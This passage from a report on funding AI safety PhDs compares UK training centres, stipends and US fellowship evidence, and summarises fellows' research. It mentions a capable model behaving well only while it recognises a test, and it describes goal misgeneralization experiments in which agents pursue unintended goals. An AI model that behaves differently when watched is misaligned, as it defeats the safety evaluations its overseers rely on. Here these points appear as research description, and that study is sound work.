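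The grant pays for several yearly intakes. York aims to take about twelve students each September for five years (University of York, *SAINTS CDT*). In London, the STAI CDT advertised about twelve places for 2022 (Meroño Peñuela, 2021), then took 14 students that year and 20 the next (STAI CDT, *News*). At 2026–27 rates, the minimum stipend and fee for 60 students over four years would cost about £6.5 million, before spending on staff, teaching or travel.

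The two centres match students to projects in opposite ways. London applicants ranked up to three projects from a list and wrote a three- or four-page proposal for their first choice, according to STAI CDT's *Apply Now*. They could also propose their own project. Supervisors then interviewed the candidates, and each student registered at the lead supervisor's university.

York doesn't ask applicants for a proposal or a preferred supervisor. Academics read anonymised forms, then invite the best applicants to a day of group discussions and interviews. Students and supervisors agree on a project after York makes its offers. York collects references only at the end, so a letter from a famous researcher should help less than it probably did with Open Philanthropy.

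Students at both centres learn together and also do their own research. York's students spend much of their first six months on taught courses and teamwork. The London programme includes core modules, a hackathon and a group project with a company. Its first intake worked with Royal Mail, the British postal company.

University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* lists more than thirty partners, including companies, regulators and charities. The partners supply data and case studies, host students on placements, and in some cases expect to hire graduates. One of them, the air traffic control company NATS, says in University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS* that it wants research it can use in its own industry. The London centre reports more than £1 million in industry funding on its STAI CDT home page.

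| | Safe and Trusted AI centre | SAINTS | Buterin fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the university | The student, from two | Fixed | The student |
| When the student settles on a topic | Before the offer | After the offer | Before the award |
| Length | Four years | Four years | Five years |
| Yearly stipend | £21,237 (2024–25) | £31,000 or £21,000 (2026–27) | $40,000 in the US, UK and Canada |
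| Students per year | 14 and 20 in 2022 and 2023 | About 12 | 2 to 8 |

Funding for a place at a centre is tied to that centre. London students could change their project only with their supervisors' agreement and within the centre's subject. Students already enrolled on a PhD elsewhere had to withdraw and start again to join, which would make the centre a poor route for someone who discovers AI safety in their third year.

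In return, students at a centre don't have to persuade a professor to supervise a safety topic, as a Buterin fellow may have to. They also see their classmates far more often than Open Philanthropy's fellows, who were meant to meet once or twice a year. A student can't always combine a place at a centre with an outside fellowship. York usually turns away applicants who bring their own funding, because its grant already covers all 60 places, while the London centre welcomed them.

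### Checkable models at King's and Imperial

Imperial College London's *Safe & Trusted AI CDT* (2019) announced the London centre in March 2019. According to STAI CDT's *PhD programme*, the centre concentrates on symbolic AI, which represents a problem with facts and rules that people can read. Most modern AI systems instead depend on large collections of learned numbers. The advantage of a symbolic model is that a computer can check it against a safety requirement.

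Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine from its charging dock to a ward three steps away, then returns. Its battery holds up to ten units of charge, and each step uses one. Staff can send it out whenever at least five units remain. The safety requirement is that the robot never runs out of power away from the dock.

The robot can be at the dock, at the ward, or at one of two points in the corridor on the way out or back, which makes six stages of the journey. With eleven possible battery levels, from zero to ten, there are only 66 combinations, and a program can apply the rules to all of them. It would find that a robot leaving with five units reaches the ward with two and runs out one step short of the dock. Staff who tested the robot only after a full charge would never see this failure. If the designers raise the minimum to six units, the program can confirm that no permitted journey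 ends in the corridor.

This proof holds only under the model's assumptions. If the battery ages and a step starts to use 1.1 units, a robot that leaves with six units can still get stuck.

Verification is harder for neural networks, but possible for small ones. Patrick Henriksen, the centre's first graduate, wrote his thesis on proving that a network gives the same answer when noise or changing light disturbs its input (STAI CDT, 2023). For example, a tiny network might recognise a stop sign whenever 3a − 2b is above zero, where a and b are two measurements of an image. If the camera reads a as 0.6 and b as 0.4, and noise can shift each by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. This is above zero, so noise of that size cannot change the answer.

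Real networks feed such sums through many units. A common type of unit can be either on or off, so thirty of them allow about a billion patterns. Benedikt Brückner, who studies the problem at the centre, said in STAI CDT's *Benedikt Brückner* that existing algorithms could not verify large, state-of-the-art networks. Language models are also hard to verify because nobody knows how to write a requirement like "do not deceive the user" as a formula.

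Researchers can avoid both problems by checking the network's proposed actions instead of verifying the network itself. Omar Adalat, another student at the centre, uses logical rules about sequences of events to block unsafe actions by a system that learns by trial and error. The centre accepted machine learning projects like this as long as applicants could identify a symbolic component and explain how it made the system safer.

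The centre seems to have stopped funding new students itself after the 2023 intake. In 2024 it advertised at least four studentships with outside funding. One of them, partly funded by the telecoms company BT, came with a stipend of £23,237. STAI CDT's *Apply Now* (2025) listed a single place, starting in June 2025, on a project about auditing AI assistants that write articles. Students who want similar training can now apply to STaR-AI, which also covers law and the effects of AI on work.

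### Safety cases at York

SAINTS trains students in safety assurance, a field that developed in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They learn to show that autonomous systems are safe and stay safe as the software and its surroundings change. Students come from law, philosophy, sociology and the health sciences as well as computing, and those who can't program attend a short course before they start.

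The central document in safety assurance is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It first describes the system, its setting and the ways it could cause harm. For each danger, it makes a claim about how that danger is controlled and gives supporting evidence. It also states the argument's assumptions.

In its bid for the centre, York's team gave the example of an AI service for cancer screening that must adapt to different regions and new medical knowledge. The table shows part of an invented safety case for such a service. The overall claim is that the service is safe enough to help radiologists read breast scans at three named hospitals.

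| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The system rarely misses a cancer | Results on 20,000 scans that it did not see in training | A hospital buys a different scanner |
| It works about equally well for all groups of patients | Error rates by age and ethnicity | Some groups have too few patients to measure |
| Radiologists catch its mistakes | A trial that mixed in deliberately wrong results | Staff come to trust the system and check less |
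| The hospitals will notice if it gets worse | Monthly audits, with a named person who can switch it off | Missed cancers may take years to appear |

Three of the four problems in the last column could arise after the hospitals start using the system, even if nobody changes the software, so a safety case written only before launch would go out of date. York lists "dynamic safety cases" among its research topics, along with safe retraining, human oversight and the handover of control between people and machines.

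A known weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved and may fail to look for a danger that would count against it. If the argument is neat, a reader who checks only the stated claims can also miss a hazard it leaves out. York hopes to train people who could work for regulators, which would partly address these problems.

### The £31,000 stipend

Until recently SAINTS paid roughly the national minimum, with a stipend of £20,780 on its main web page. For 2026–27 it advertised £31,000 to students who pay British "home" fees and £21,000 to international students, according to the University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. The extra money comes from TechExpert, a pilot that gives 500 domestic doctoral students up to £10,000 more a year. The UK government's *TechExpert* lists SAINTS among several dozen participating programmes,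 most of them unrelated to AI safety.

The pilot is meant to test whether better pay makes a PhD competitive with a first job in industry, according to the University of Edinburgh's *TechExpert* (2025). The stipend is tax-free, so an employee who pays 20% income tax and 8% national insurance on earnings above £12,570 would need a salary of about £38,000 to take home the same £31,000. That could well persuade someone choosing between York and an ordinary graduate job, but it is unlikely to sway anyone with an offer from a leading AI company, since even Anthropic's temporary research fellowship pays several times as much.

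The pilot's budget is £48.4 million, or nearly £97,000 per student. Four years of the full top-up would cost only £40,000 per student, so more than half the money must be for something else. The government promises "wraparound support" but doesn't give a breakdown.

York closed applications for 2026 entry in January 2026 and planned to open the competition for 2027 entry in November or December. This makes SAINTS one of the few safety programmes with places for new doctoral students in 2027.

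### How much of this research concerns misaligned AI?

The London centre's students work on a wide range of subjects. The table sorts the 22 students whose research is described on two STAI CDT profile pages, *Nathalie Kirch* and *Shahin Honarvar*, by how closely that research relates to AI that pursues goals its designers did not intend.

| Main subject | Students | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI that pursues the wrong goals | 2 | Matt MacDermott (safe learning and alignment); Basak Kocaoglu (systems that exploit loopholes in their goals) |
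| Understanding, testing or constraining learned models | 7 | Nathalie Kirch (the inner workings of language models); Omar Adalat (blocking unsafe actions); Benedikt Brückner (verifying neural networks) |
| Robots, bias, explanations, applications and general performance | 13 | Rui Wang (crime prediction in London); Madeleine Waller (biased datasets); Ma'ayan Armony (common sense in robot planning) |

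Only two of the 22 students profiled study misalignment directly, and another seven are developing methods that could help with it. These shares are rough because the profiles are short and cover only some of the centre's students. Some classifications are also debatable. Luke Thorburn, for example, wants to align recommender systems with society's interests, which is alignment in a looser sense.

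The projects offered in 2024 were just as varied. Applicants could study deceptive AI, reasoning inside language models, demand forecasting for logistics firms, or tiny robots that deliver cancer drugs. Most of these projects would need a plan linking them to existential risk to meet the Future of Life Institute's strict definition.

The centres have never claimed to be mainly about existential risk. King's College London's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI* made the original case for the programme by pointing to autonomous vehicles and image recognition as areas where AI might already be unsafe, because nobody could give enough assurance about how it would behave. It defined a safe system as one with "some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour". Elizabeth Black, the centre's director, argued in King's College London's *Reimagining AI futures* that people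 also need to know when and how organisations use AI, for example in mortgage decisions, and to be confident it won't worsen inequality.

York based its case on the number of AI systems already entering hospitals, vehicles and other places where a failure can injure people. Its team argued that these systems and their users keep changing after launch, so someone has to know how to keep the systems safe for as long as they are in use. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral training centre for next generation of safe AI experts* reports that the foundation's earlier work with York, which began in 2018, had identified a need for PhD graduates who could work with industry and regulators.

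These are good reasons for a government to pay for the training, whether or not powerful AI ever escapes human control. They also overlap somewhat with concerns about that risk, since human oversight and monitoring after launch matter as much for a very capable general system as for a screening service. York's introductory reading list includes *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, whose first author, Dan Hendrycks, was an Open Philanthropy fellow.

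But the standard methods assume a system that isn't trying to pass the test. A system that reads breast scans makes the same errors whether or not an inspector is watching. A capable model that recognises a test might behave well only until the test is over, which would make the results in its safety case much weaker evidence. A York graduate who moved into alignment would bring useful discipline about claims and evidence but would have to learn how to deal with deception.

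Public and private money sometimes support the same student. Francis Rhys Ward joined the London centre in 2020 and worked on reward learning and game theory, according to STAI CDT's *Francis Rhys Ward*. He also received two small grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. The centre presumably covered the main costs of his PhD, which would explain how small grants could be enough.

### What graduates have done

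The London centre has published news about individual graduates rather than figures for whole intakes. Henriksen passed the final examination in 2023 and joined Safe Intelligence, an Imperial spinout, to continue working on robust machine learning. Richard Willis moved to a postdoctoral project on how groups of AI agents cooperate, funded by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and supports safety research. STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025) describes the project as one of 20 winners in a grant round.

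Both jobs are close to the centre's subject, but a centre is more likely to publicise a graduate who stays in the field than one who joins a bank. When asked in 2021 where its students went, the centre said it was too early to know. It cited graduates of similar programmes at the two universities, who had gone into academia, start-ups, large technology companies, banks and consultancies. York's first full-time students should finish in 2028.

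### The American fellowship that can pay for safety

The closest American equivalent to the private fellowships is the National Science Foundation (NSF) Graduate Research Fellowship, which has supported science and engineering students since 1952. It provides three years of funding and is not reserved for safety research, but a fellow in machine learning can use it to work on safety. Economists have used the fellowship to study the effects of independent funding because the award goes to a student rather than a professor's project.

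The programme made 1,500 new awards in 2025, a third fewer than the average of 2,261 over the previous three years, according to Grant Witness, a group that tracks cuts to American research funding. The NSF initially announced 1,000 awards, then added 500 after protests. The added awards went heavily to AI and quantum science, and none went to the life sciences.

The money committed to the fellowships rose at the same time, from $228 million in 2024 to $387 million. Grant Witness attributes the increase to a change in accounting. The NSF used to set aside one year of support at a time, but in 2025 it apparently set aside all three years at once for each new fellow.

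Switching to paying for each fellowship in full upfront temporarily reduces the number of awards. Suppose an agency can pay for 3,000 student-years annually and normally takes 1,000 new fellows for three years each. In the year it switches, it still owes 2,000 student-years to the two previous classes, so it can fully fund only 333 new fellows. The next class can have 667 fellows, and the one after that 1,000. The agency has spent the same amount every year but has funded 1,000 fewer people. The NSF softened the effect in 2025 by committing more money.

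The number of awards clearly fell. Grant Witness believes the government probably intended to hide a cut, though the spending records alone can't prove this. Congress then reduced the programme's budget from $325 million to $285 million for 2026, and Grant Witness forecast about 1,100 new awards for that year.

The rules for 2026 also exclude students in their second year of graduate school, some of whom had been waiting to apply. Students who become interested in safety after a year of courses therefore cannot apply for the fellowship. In February 2026 the NSF began to reject some applications without sending them to reviewers. Most of the 50 or more rejections that Grant Witness examined were in the life sciences.

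A student who wants to work on AI safety therefore faces a smaller programme that seems to favour AI in general, which helps students who want to build more capable models just as much. Universities also lose money that would have freed their own funds for other students.

### Government research grants

The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a group of funders that offered £15 million in 2025 for research on keeping AI systems from taking dangerous actions. Its grants are normally between £50,000 and £1 million per project, and they fund research teams rather than degrees. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host institution for the whole grant. Most British PhD students don't have one, so they can join a project but not lead it.

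The project accepts applicants from other countries, and in much of continental Europe doctoral students are university employees. Under the rule, a student there who showed the capacity to run their research could in principle lead an application that an equally qualified student in London could not.

Even then, the grant would be an awkward way to pay for a PhD. The recommended length is six months to two years, training costs are excluded, and the funding agreement ends if the lead applicant moves to another university. The funders will pay the salaries of staff who work directly on the project, which could include an employed doctoral researcher. For most students, this money will therefore look much like a research assistantship.

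The European Union pays for doctoral research more directly through its Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme, which is open to every field. Abdelrahman Sayed Sayed, one of its fellows at Université Gustave Eiffel in France, is developing ways to verify neural networks that describe continuous change, for use in autonomous vehicles. The fellowship has also taken him to Norway to apply the theory to vessels at sea, according to AIhub's *Formal verification for safety evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (2026). His topic would have fitted easily into the London centre. Canada's federal research councils also offer doctoral scholarships across the sciences, so a student there can propose a safety topic but must compete with applicants from many other fields.

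## Does a student's own funding change the choice of advisor and university?

Portable funding, unlike a place at a public training centre, should let a student work with whichever professor would supervise them best. In the 2019 forum discussion about scholarships for safety PhDs, the user who proposed the scholarships relied heavily on this freedom in arguing for them.

### The case for portable funding

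The user argued that students who bring their own money are best able to negotiate good supervision, a place at a strong university and freedom in their research. Professors have a reason to listen, since at MIT a fellow can save an advisor nearly $114,000 a year. The user also thought a keen student is one of the best ways to interest a professor in a new topic. A funder that gave the money to professors and let them choose the students would lose this benefit.

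Another participant doubted the premise, because good candidates in the United States rarely go without funding. Even a fully funded student usually has to work on something that excites the supervisor, because the supervisor will otherwise give less help.

The proposer replied that students could pick supervisors who already cared about safety, such as Marcus Hutter or Jacob Steinhardt. This avoids the problem of an indifferent supervisor, but it weakens the claim about attracting professors to the field, because a student who joins a safety group doesn't recruit anyone new. A student who picks a professor from outside the field might recruit one, but may also spend five years with an advisor who has little interest in the thesis.

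The proposal was for at most three scholarships a year, so it needed only a few strong students who lacked funding. A third participant thought existing grantmakers would probably help someone who wanted to work on safety with Hutter and lacked only the money.

The proposer suggested requiring admission to a top-ten university to avoid attracting students whom nobody else would fund. Under that rule, the list of fellows' universities would look impressive even if the money had not helped anyone get in.

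### What would count as evidence

Funding could affect whether a university admits the student, which advisor the student works with, what they study together, and whether a professor takes up AI safety for the first time. The table lists what would show each effect and what people might mistake for it.

| Possible effect | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Students who narrowly win an award get into stronger departments than those who narrowly miss | Fellows attend famous universities |
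| Choice of advisor | Narrow winners get their preferred advisor more often than narrow losers | Fellows have well-known advisors |
| Choice of topic | Winners' projects move further from their advisors' existing grants | Fellows write theses on safety |
| New advisors | Professors who gain a fellow start working on safety, and continue after the fellow leaves, more often than similar professors without one | Fellows' advisors publish on safety |

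An award can affect admission only if the student hears about it in time. Open Philanthropy usually chose its fellows in April or May, while American universities commonly ask admitted students to decide by 15 April. Of its 41 fellows, 35 had already started their PhDs, so the fellowship could not have affected their admission, though it could still have helped them change topic or advisor. The Future of Life Institute's fellowship was more likely to affect admission, because the institute originally designed it for students who had not yet started their PhDs.

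Neither funder appears to have compared its fellows with the applicants it narrowly rejected. The best available evidence comes from the NSF fellowship, which American students can use at any accredited US university.

### Comparing fellows with students who just missed out

The NSF publishes the names of its fellows and of applicants who receive an honourable mention, which comes with no money. Researchers can therefore compare two groups of promising students, only one of which had its own funding.

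Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program*, surveyed 7,014 fellows and 3,199 students with honourable mentions, all from the 1994 to 2011 competitions. About 78% of the people they contacted responded. To estimate the fellowship's effects, they left out the highest-rated fellows and compared the rest with honourable mentions from the same quality group. They also weighted the answers to make the backgrounds of the fellows and honourable mentions more alike.

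The weighting had to correct for large differences between the two groups. In the 1994–1998 competitions, women made up 59.5% of these fellows but only 23.0% of the honourable mentions. The weighting could not correct for unrecorded differences, such as how determined a student was to do independent research.

In *Training across the academy*, Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021) used public records instead of students' memories. Their main sample had 3,678 students from the 1995 to 2005 competitions, split almost evenly between fellows and honourable mentions. They first matched students by gender, type of undergraduate college, graduate university and field, then refined the match with details such as earlier publications. They tracked each student's publications from five years before the award decision to ten years after it.

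Both studies use data from before companies began to compete so hard for machine learning researchers. The NSF restricts its fellowship to US citizens, nationals and permanent residents, whereas the safety fellowships accept applicants from any country. International students have fewer other sources of funding, so a safety fellowship could make more difference to them than these studies suggest.

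### Getting a place

The NSF fellowship seems to have had little effect on the kind of university students attended. Bartolone and colleagues found that 94.5% of fellows and 94.1% of honourable mentions went to universities in the top category for research activity. The highest-rated fellows attended private universities more often than honourable mentions did (49.6% compared with 43.9%), but they were also stronger applicants. For fellows in the same quality group as the honourable mentions, the figure was 46.0%, which was not statistically significantly different from that of the honourable mentions.

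These categories are too broad to detect a move from a good computer science department to one of the best. In addition, 58% of fellows and 72% of honourable mentions were already in graduate school when they heard the result, so many had chosen a university before they could use the award. A better test would include only students who were still undergraduates at that point. Graddy-Reed and colleagues could not test the choice of university because they deliberately compared students at the same universities.

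Fellowship money can create more places for students overall, even if it does not help the fellow get in. In *Training the scientific workforce*, Blume-Kohout and Adhikari (2016) studied American biomedical departments and their recent PhD graduates. They used instrumental variables, a method that isolates changes in funding whose causes should affect students only through the funding itself. When departments gained fellowships and traineeships from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), their total graduate enrolment rose, particularly among women.

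Whether the same happens in machine learning depends on what limits enrolment. A department limited by money can take another student who brings funding. But where professors already have as many students as they can supervise, funding may matter only in choosing between two equally good applicants. The best-known machine learning groups are probably closer to the second case, since they have far more strong applicants than places.

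On the other hand, universities have more to gain from a safety fellow than from an NSF fellow. In 2012 the NSF paid universities $12,000 a year towards each fellow's education and did not let them charge the fellow any more for required tuition and fees. The Future of Life Institute pays the full tuition, which at MIT is more than five times that amount.

### Choosing an advisor

Bartolone and colleagues measured most effects in standard deviations, which compare the gap between two groups with the spread within them. An effect of 0.10 is small. It means the average fellow would score higher than 54% of the honourable mentions, compared with 50% if the fellowship had no effect.

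The effect on how easily students thought they could change advisors was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.13 in one of the additional models, which also allowed for differences between universities and between groups of students. Fellows did not rate the guidance they received, or the reputation of their programme and professors, significantly higher than students with honourable mentions did.

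In the survey, 66% of fellows and 64% of honourable mentions agreed that they had chosen their programme partly because they wanted to work with a particular professor. The survey did not cover whether they got the advisor they wanted.

The evaluators also interviewed more than 150 professors, administrators and other staff at 24 universities. Several professors said that some of their colleagues would see a fellow as a "free" student, which would probably open up places in laboratories. Others cautioned that a professor might be less willing to take a fellow because the fellow would depend less on the professor's resources, though nobody interviewed admitted to feeling this way.

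In machine learning, a professor with little grant money may welcome a fellow they could not otherwise afford, while a well-funded professor may prefer an assistant who has to work on the group's main project.

### Choosing a topic

The fellowship had a clearer effect on research freedom. Fellows reported more opportunity to choose their own projects, with an effect of 0.10. According to the professors interviewed, fellows could work on things that no existing grant would pay for. But in fields that rely on expensive equipment, they usually had to stay close to what the laboratory was already doing.

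In machine learning, the expensive equipment is computing power. A student who proves theorems or studies small models can make full use of the freedom that their own funding gives them. But a student who wants to train large models will soon spend a $10,000 research fund and may then need the advisor's computers, which can mean working on the advisor's priorities.

Choosing a project within a field is also a smaller step than moving to a new field. Bartolone and colleagues found no significant effect of the NSF fellowship on whether students changed fields, and fewer than 8% of fellows in any period did so. This is mildly discouraging for a funder that hopes money alone will draw students into safety, although NSF fellows had no particular reason to change fields.

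The result applies better to Open Philanthropy's fellowship than to the Buterin fellowship, whose funding condition may matter more than the freedom the money gives.

In a survey that Graddy-Reed and colleagues ran to help interpret their data, one fellow said the award had been "key" to choosing their own research directions. Another said that their department had not supported their proposal and that the experience felt isolating. Of the 114 students whose comments the researchers classified, 63% were positive about the programme and 7% were negative. A third of the students they emailed replied, and those with strong feelings may have been the most likely to reply.

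### Do independent students get less help?

A student who doesn't work on a professor's grant could miss out on training. Bartolone and colleagues found small negative effects, of about 0.10, on how much training fellows received and on their opportunities to take part in research through it. However, the NSF restricted research assistantships while fellows were drawing their stipends, which may have caused the gap. A safety fellow at a university like MIT, which lets fellows join sponsored projects, could avoid some of this loss.

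Graddy-Reed and colleagues concluded that the award increased students' interaction with their advisors. Fellows were 4.2 percentage points more likely to publish at least one paper with their advisor. But this measures shared authorship, not how often the two met or how much the student learned.

Fellows also published more overall, which gave them more chances to write at least one paper with their advisor, but the share of their publications written with their advisor did not change. Among 885 students whose advisors had supervised both fellows and honourable mentions, fellows were 7.4 percentage points more likely to have a joint paper, but they did not have significantly more joint papers. The results are good evidence that independent funding did not cut students off from their advisors, and much weaker evidence that it brought them closer.

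The measure would be even less useful in machine learning, where advisors put their names on most of their students' papers. A fellow and a research assistant could have identical publication lists but receive very different amounts of help from their advisors.

### Effects on papers and careers

The main results of the general fellowship studies are below. A rise in the chance of an outcome from 80% to 82.5% is 2.5 percentage points.

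| Study | Comparison | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Graddy-Reed and colleagues, 2021 | NSF fellows and honourable mentions in four broad areas of science | PhD completion up 2.5 points; academic research jobs up 4.3 points; no significant effect on tenure-track jobs |
| Graddy-Reed and colleagues, 2018 | NSF fellows and honourable mentions in the life sciences | About two-thirds of an extra publication after ten years |
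| Bartolone and colleagues | NSF fellows and honourable mentions with similar ratings | More students finished a PhD within ten years; those who finished were no faster |
| Blume-Kohout and Adhikari | Biomedical PhDs with different types of funding | Research assistants more likely than fellows and trainees to take research jobs |

*The Effect of R&D Investment on Graduate Student Productivity* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and Ross, 2018) examined an award worth $91,000 over three years. It compared how much the output of recipients and non-recipients changed after the award decision, so a steady difference between the groups would not count as an effect. The benefit was limited and went mainly to students who had not published before they applied.

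The 2021 study similarly found that the fellowship did not increase the number of papers among the top tenth of publishers. This test would miss some of any effect, because it identified top publishers partly by what they published after the award. Still, if students with strong records gain least, Open Philanthropy was choosing people whose output its money was unlikely to change much.

These figures also depend on the field, because a biologist may need years of experiments for one article, while a machine learning student can publish several conference papers in that time. When Graddy-Reed and colleagues included conference papers, books and chapters, the award raised a student's running total by about 0.7 publications. They did not report a separate effect for computer science.

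Different comparisons may explain why Blume-Kohout and Adhikari's result in favour of research assistants seems to conflict with the 2021 study. In the 2021 study, many students with honourable mentions supported themselves by teaching, so the NSF fellowship often replaced work that offered less research experience than an assistantship. That study also found no significant effect on research jobs once it included those outside universities.

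A machine learning student who would otherwise have had a research assistantship is closer to the biomedical comparison, while one who would otherwise have taught for several years is closer to the NSF comparison. Neither result is much evidence about safety work, since a job making models more capable would also count as research.

### Bringing a professor into AI safety

None of these studies measured whether students change what their professors work on. The closest evidence is a comment by one advisor in the survey by Graddy-Reed and colleagues, describing a student's award as a productive chance to "branch out my research in a new direction". The comment shows that students can have this effect, but not how often they do.

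A funder could look for the same effect in publication records, but a rise in safety papers might not be enough to show it. Suppose a professor published one safety paper in the three years before a fellow arrived and six in the three years after. If the fellow was an author of all six, the professor may just have been supervising one student's thesis. The evidence would be stronger if the professor wrote safety papers with other students, applied for a safety grant or took on another safety student after the fellow had left.

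Even then, the professor might have moved into safety without the fellow, as many researchers have in recent years. The funder would have to compare professors who gained a fellow with similar professors whose prospective student narrowly missed an award.

### The advisor who must agree

The Future of Life Institute's postdoctoral award has a requirement similar to its rule that an advisor must confirm support for existential safety work. According to Harvard University's *Future of Life Institute*, a mentor, usually a professor, must commit in writing to support the applicant's existential safety research if the institute makes the award.

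The rule protects the student from one of the problems raised in 2019, in which an advisor accepts a funded student and then pushes them towards another topic. It also gives the student a reason to discuss their research topic before joining the group. The professor does not already have to be a safety researcher, so a student can still bring someone new into the field.

In a later forum discussion about PhDs for exploratory safety research, one critic called the rule reasonable, even necessary, but also a major problem. Professors have an incentive to accept a student who brings funding, whether or not they would support unusual ideas. The critic knew something about roughly a dozen professors on the institute's list of safety researchers, and guessed that only one or two of them would happily supervise a truly exploratory project. An applicant would have no easy way to identify those few.

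That guess was one person's impression, and the critic invited others to correct it. If one professor in eight were suitable, a student who approached three at random would have about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one suitable professor among them. The student might not learn which professor was suitable until well into the PhD.

The critic also objected to the institute's request for a technical specification, arguing that nobody can specify an entirely new approach in advance. The critic wanted funders to say openly that they were paying for new approaches to the central problems of alignment, and that approval from journals, conferences or professors was a separate goal.

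Supporters of exploratory PhDs thought the right advisor would solve most of this. A hands-off professor may let a funded student work on almost anything for three to five years, long enough to try two or more risky ideas. Advisors also want their students to publish good work and find good jobs, so their interests are reasonably close to their students'. A student who feels isolated can work from one of the shared offices for safety researchers in cities such as Berkeley and London.

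Others questioned whether a machine learning department was the right place. They worried that the pressure to publish would push students towards quick experiments and away from deeper questions, and some thought that mathematicians or philosophers might make better advisors. But one participant with grants to give out was not convinced by funding talented young researchers unconditionally, because they might lack mentors, useful feedback and access to advanced models.

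An unpopular approach can qualify under the rule if the professor tolerates it and agrees that the work concerns existential safety, even if the professor does not believe in the idea. The rule excludes students who cannot find such a professor, and some of them may have ideas that professors are wrong to dismiss. For such students, the institute could accept confirmation from an outside safety researcher, and the university advisor would only have to agree not to interfere. The student would then have an expert to talk to, though the advisor would still control the degree.

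### Where the safety fellows study

The table shows the universities of the two large programmes' fellows. The last column counts the five shared fellows only once.

| University or region | Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 12 | 6 | 16 |
| Stanford | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| MIT | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Other US universities | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Oxford or Cambridge | 6 | 4 | 9 |
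| Switzerland or Germany | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Toronto | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **41** | **17** | **53** |

Berkeley and Stanford account for 29 of the 53, or 55%. With MIT, Oxford and Cambridge, the share rises to 81%.

Fellowships might have helped students get into these universities, but the table could look the same even if they had no effect. Students interested in safety may choose Berkeley because it already has safety researchers, and those researchers may encourage them to apply for fellowships. If 30% of equally good applicants came from Berkeley, about 30% of the winners would too.

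It is also hard to tell from a fellow's choice of advisor whether the funding affected it. *Stephen Casper* (2025), SCAI's profile of a contributor to a Singaporean AI conference, lists the Buterin fellow as a member of MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group, advised by Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Casper had earlier worked with CHAI at Berkeley, and a student with that background might well have joined the group without the fellowship, though it may have given Casper more freedom there. The group already had "alignment" in its name, so the fellowship would not have introduced it to the subject.

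To learn which came first, a funder could ask all its finalists, before announcing the results, where they have offers and which advisor they most want. It could then check where the winners and runners-up went. Because fellowship classes are small, gathering enough data would take a long time. If 14 of 20 winners and 8 of 20 runners-up got their preferred advisor, the gap would look large but could plausibly be due to chance, and the Future of Life Institute has taken five years to choose 17 fellows.

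## What safety research did the fellows produce?

Fellows have studied AI agents that learn the wrong goal, rewards that produce unintended behavior, knowledge hidden inside language models, look-ahead in a chess program, and cooperation between AI agents. Lauro Langosco, Cassidy Laidlaw, Collin Burns, Erik Jenner and Zhijing Jin each co-wrote one of the five papers described here. All five were in Open Philanthropy's 2021 or 2022 class, and Jenner and Jin also held Buterin fellowships. Langosco's paper first appeared before the award, so the fellowship cannot have paid for the original work. The other four papers appeared during the awards and name at least one of the two funders.

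### Agents that learn the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies failures in which an AI agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong purpose. The researchers consider this more dangerous than an agent losing its skills, since a competent agent can do more damage.

Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only points in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end.

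The reward was correct throughout. During training, running right had earned the same points as reaching the coin, and was apparently easier to learn. To find out what the agent was heading for, the researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. Yet the critic, which estimates future reward, gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall, so it had learned a different wrong goal from the part of the agent that chooses its moves.

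The paper's formal definition compares two probabilities of the agent's path, τ. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability if the agent is following a fixed pattern of behaviour with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward but p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ). In a small maze, an agent that reliably went to the goal's old location had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for one that got stuck. The calculation is impractical in large environments.

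The agent missed the coin much less often when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. Langosco and Jack Koch had independently proposed demonstrating the problem. Langosco also helped train the CoinRun agent and modify the games, and ran the experiments that varied the training levels.

In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggested that it had learned to follow colour more than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. Computer images represent yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to detect the line through either colour channel. Many agents chose a green line over the yellow gem,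 probably because they had learned to look for green. Which channel an agent used could depend on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. The agents did learn unintended goals, but the apparent preference for colour over shape was partly an accident of training.

Usman Anwar, another 2022 fellow, co-authored *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), which examines why a little variety in training levels may not prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. If the wrong goal fails on only 1% of levels, and the score on each level runs from 0 to 1, an agent with that goal loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore never correct it. In two of the paper's three maze games, ordinary training kept producing agents with the wrong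 goal until the share of levels on which that goal failed reached about 10%.

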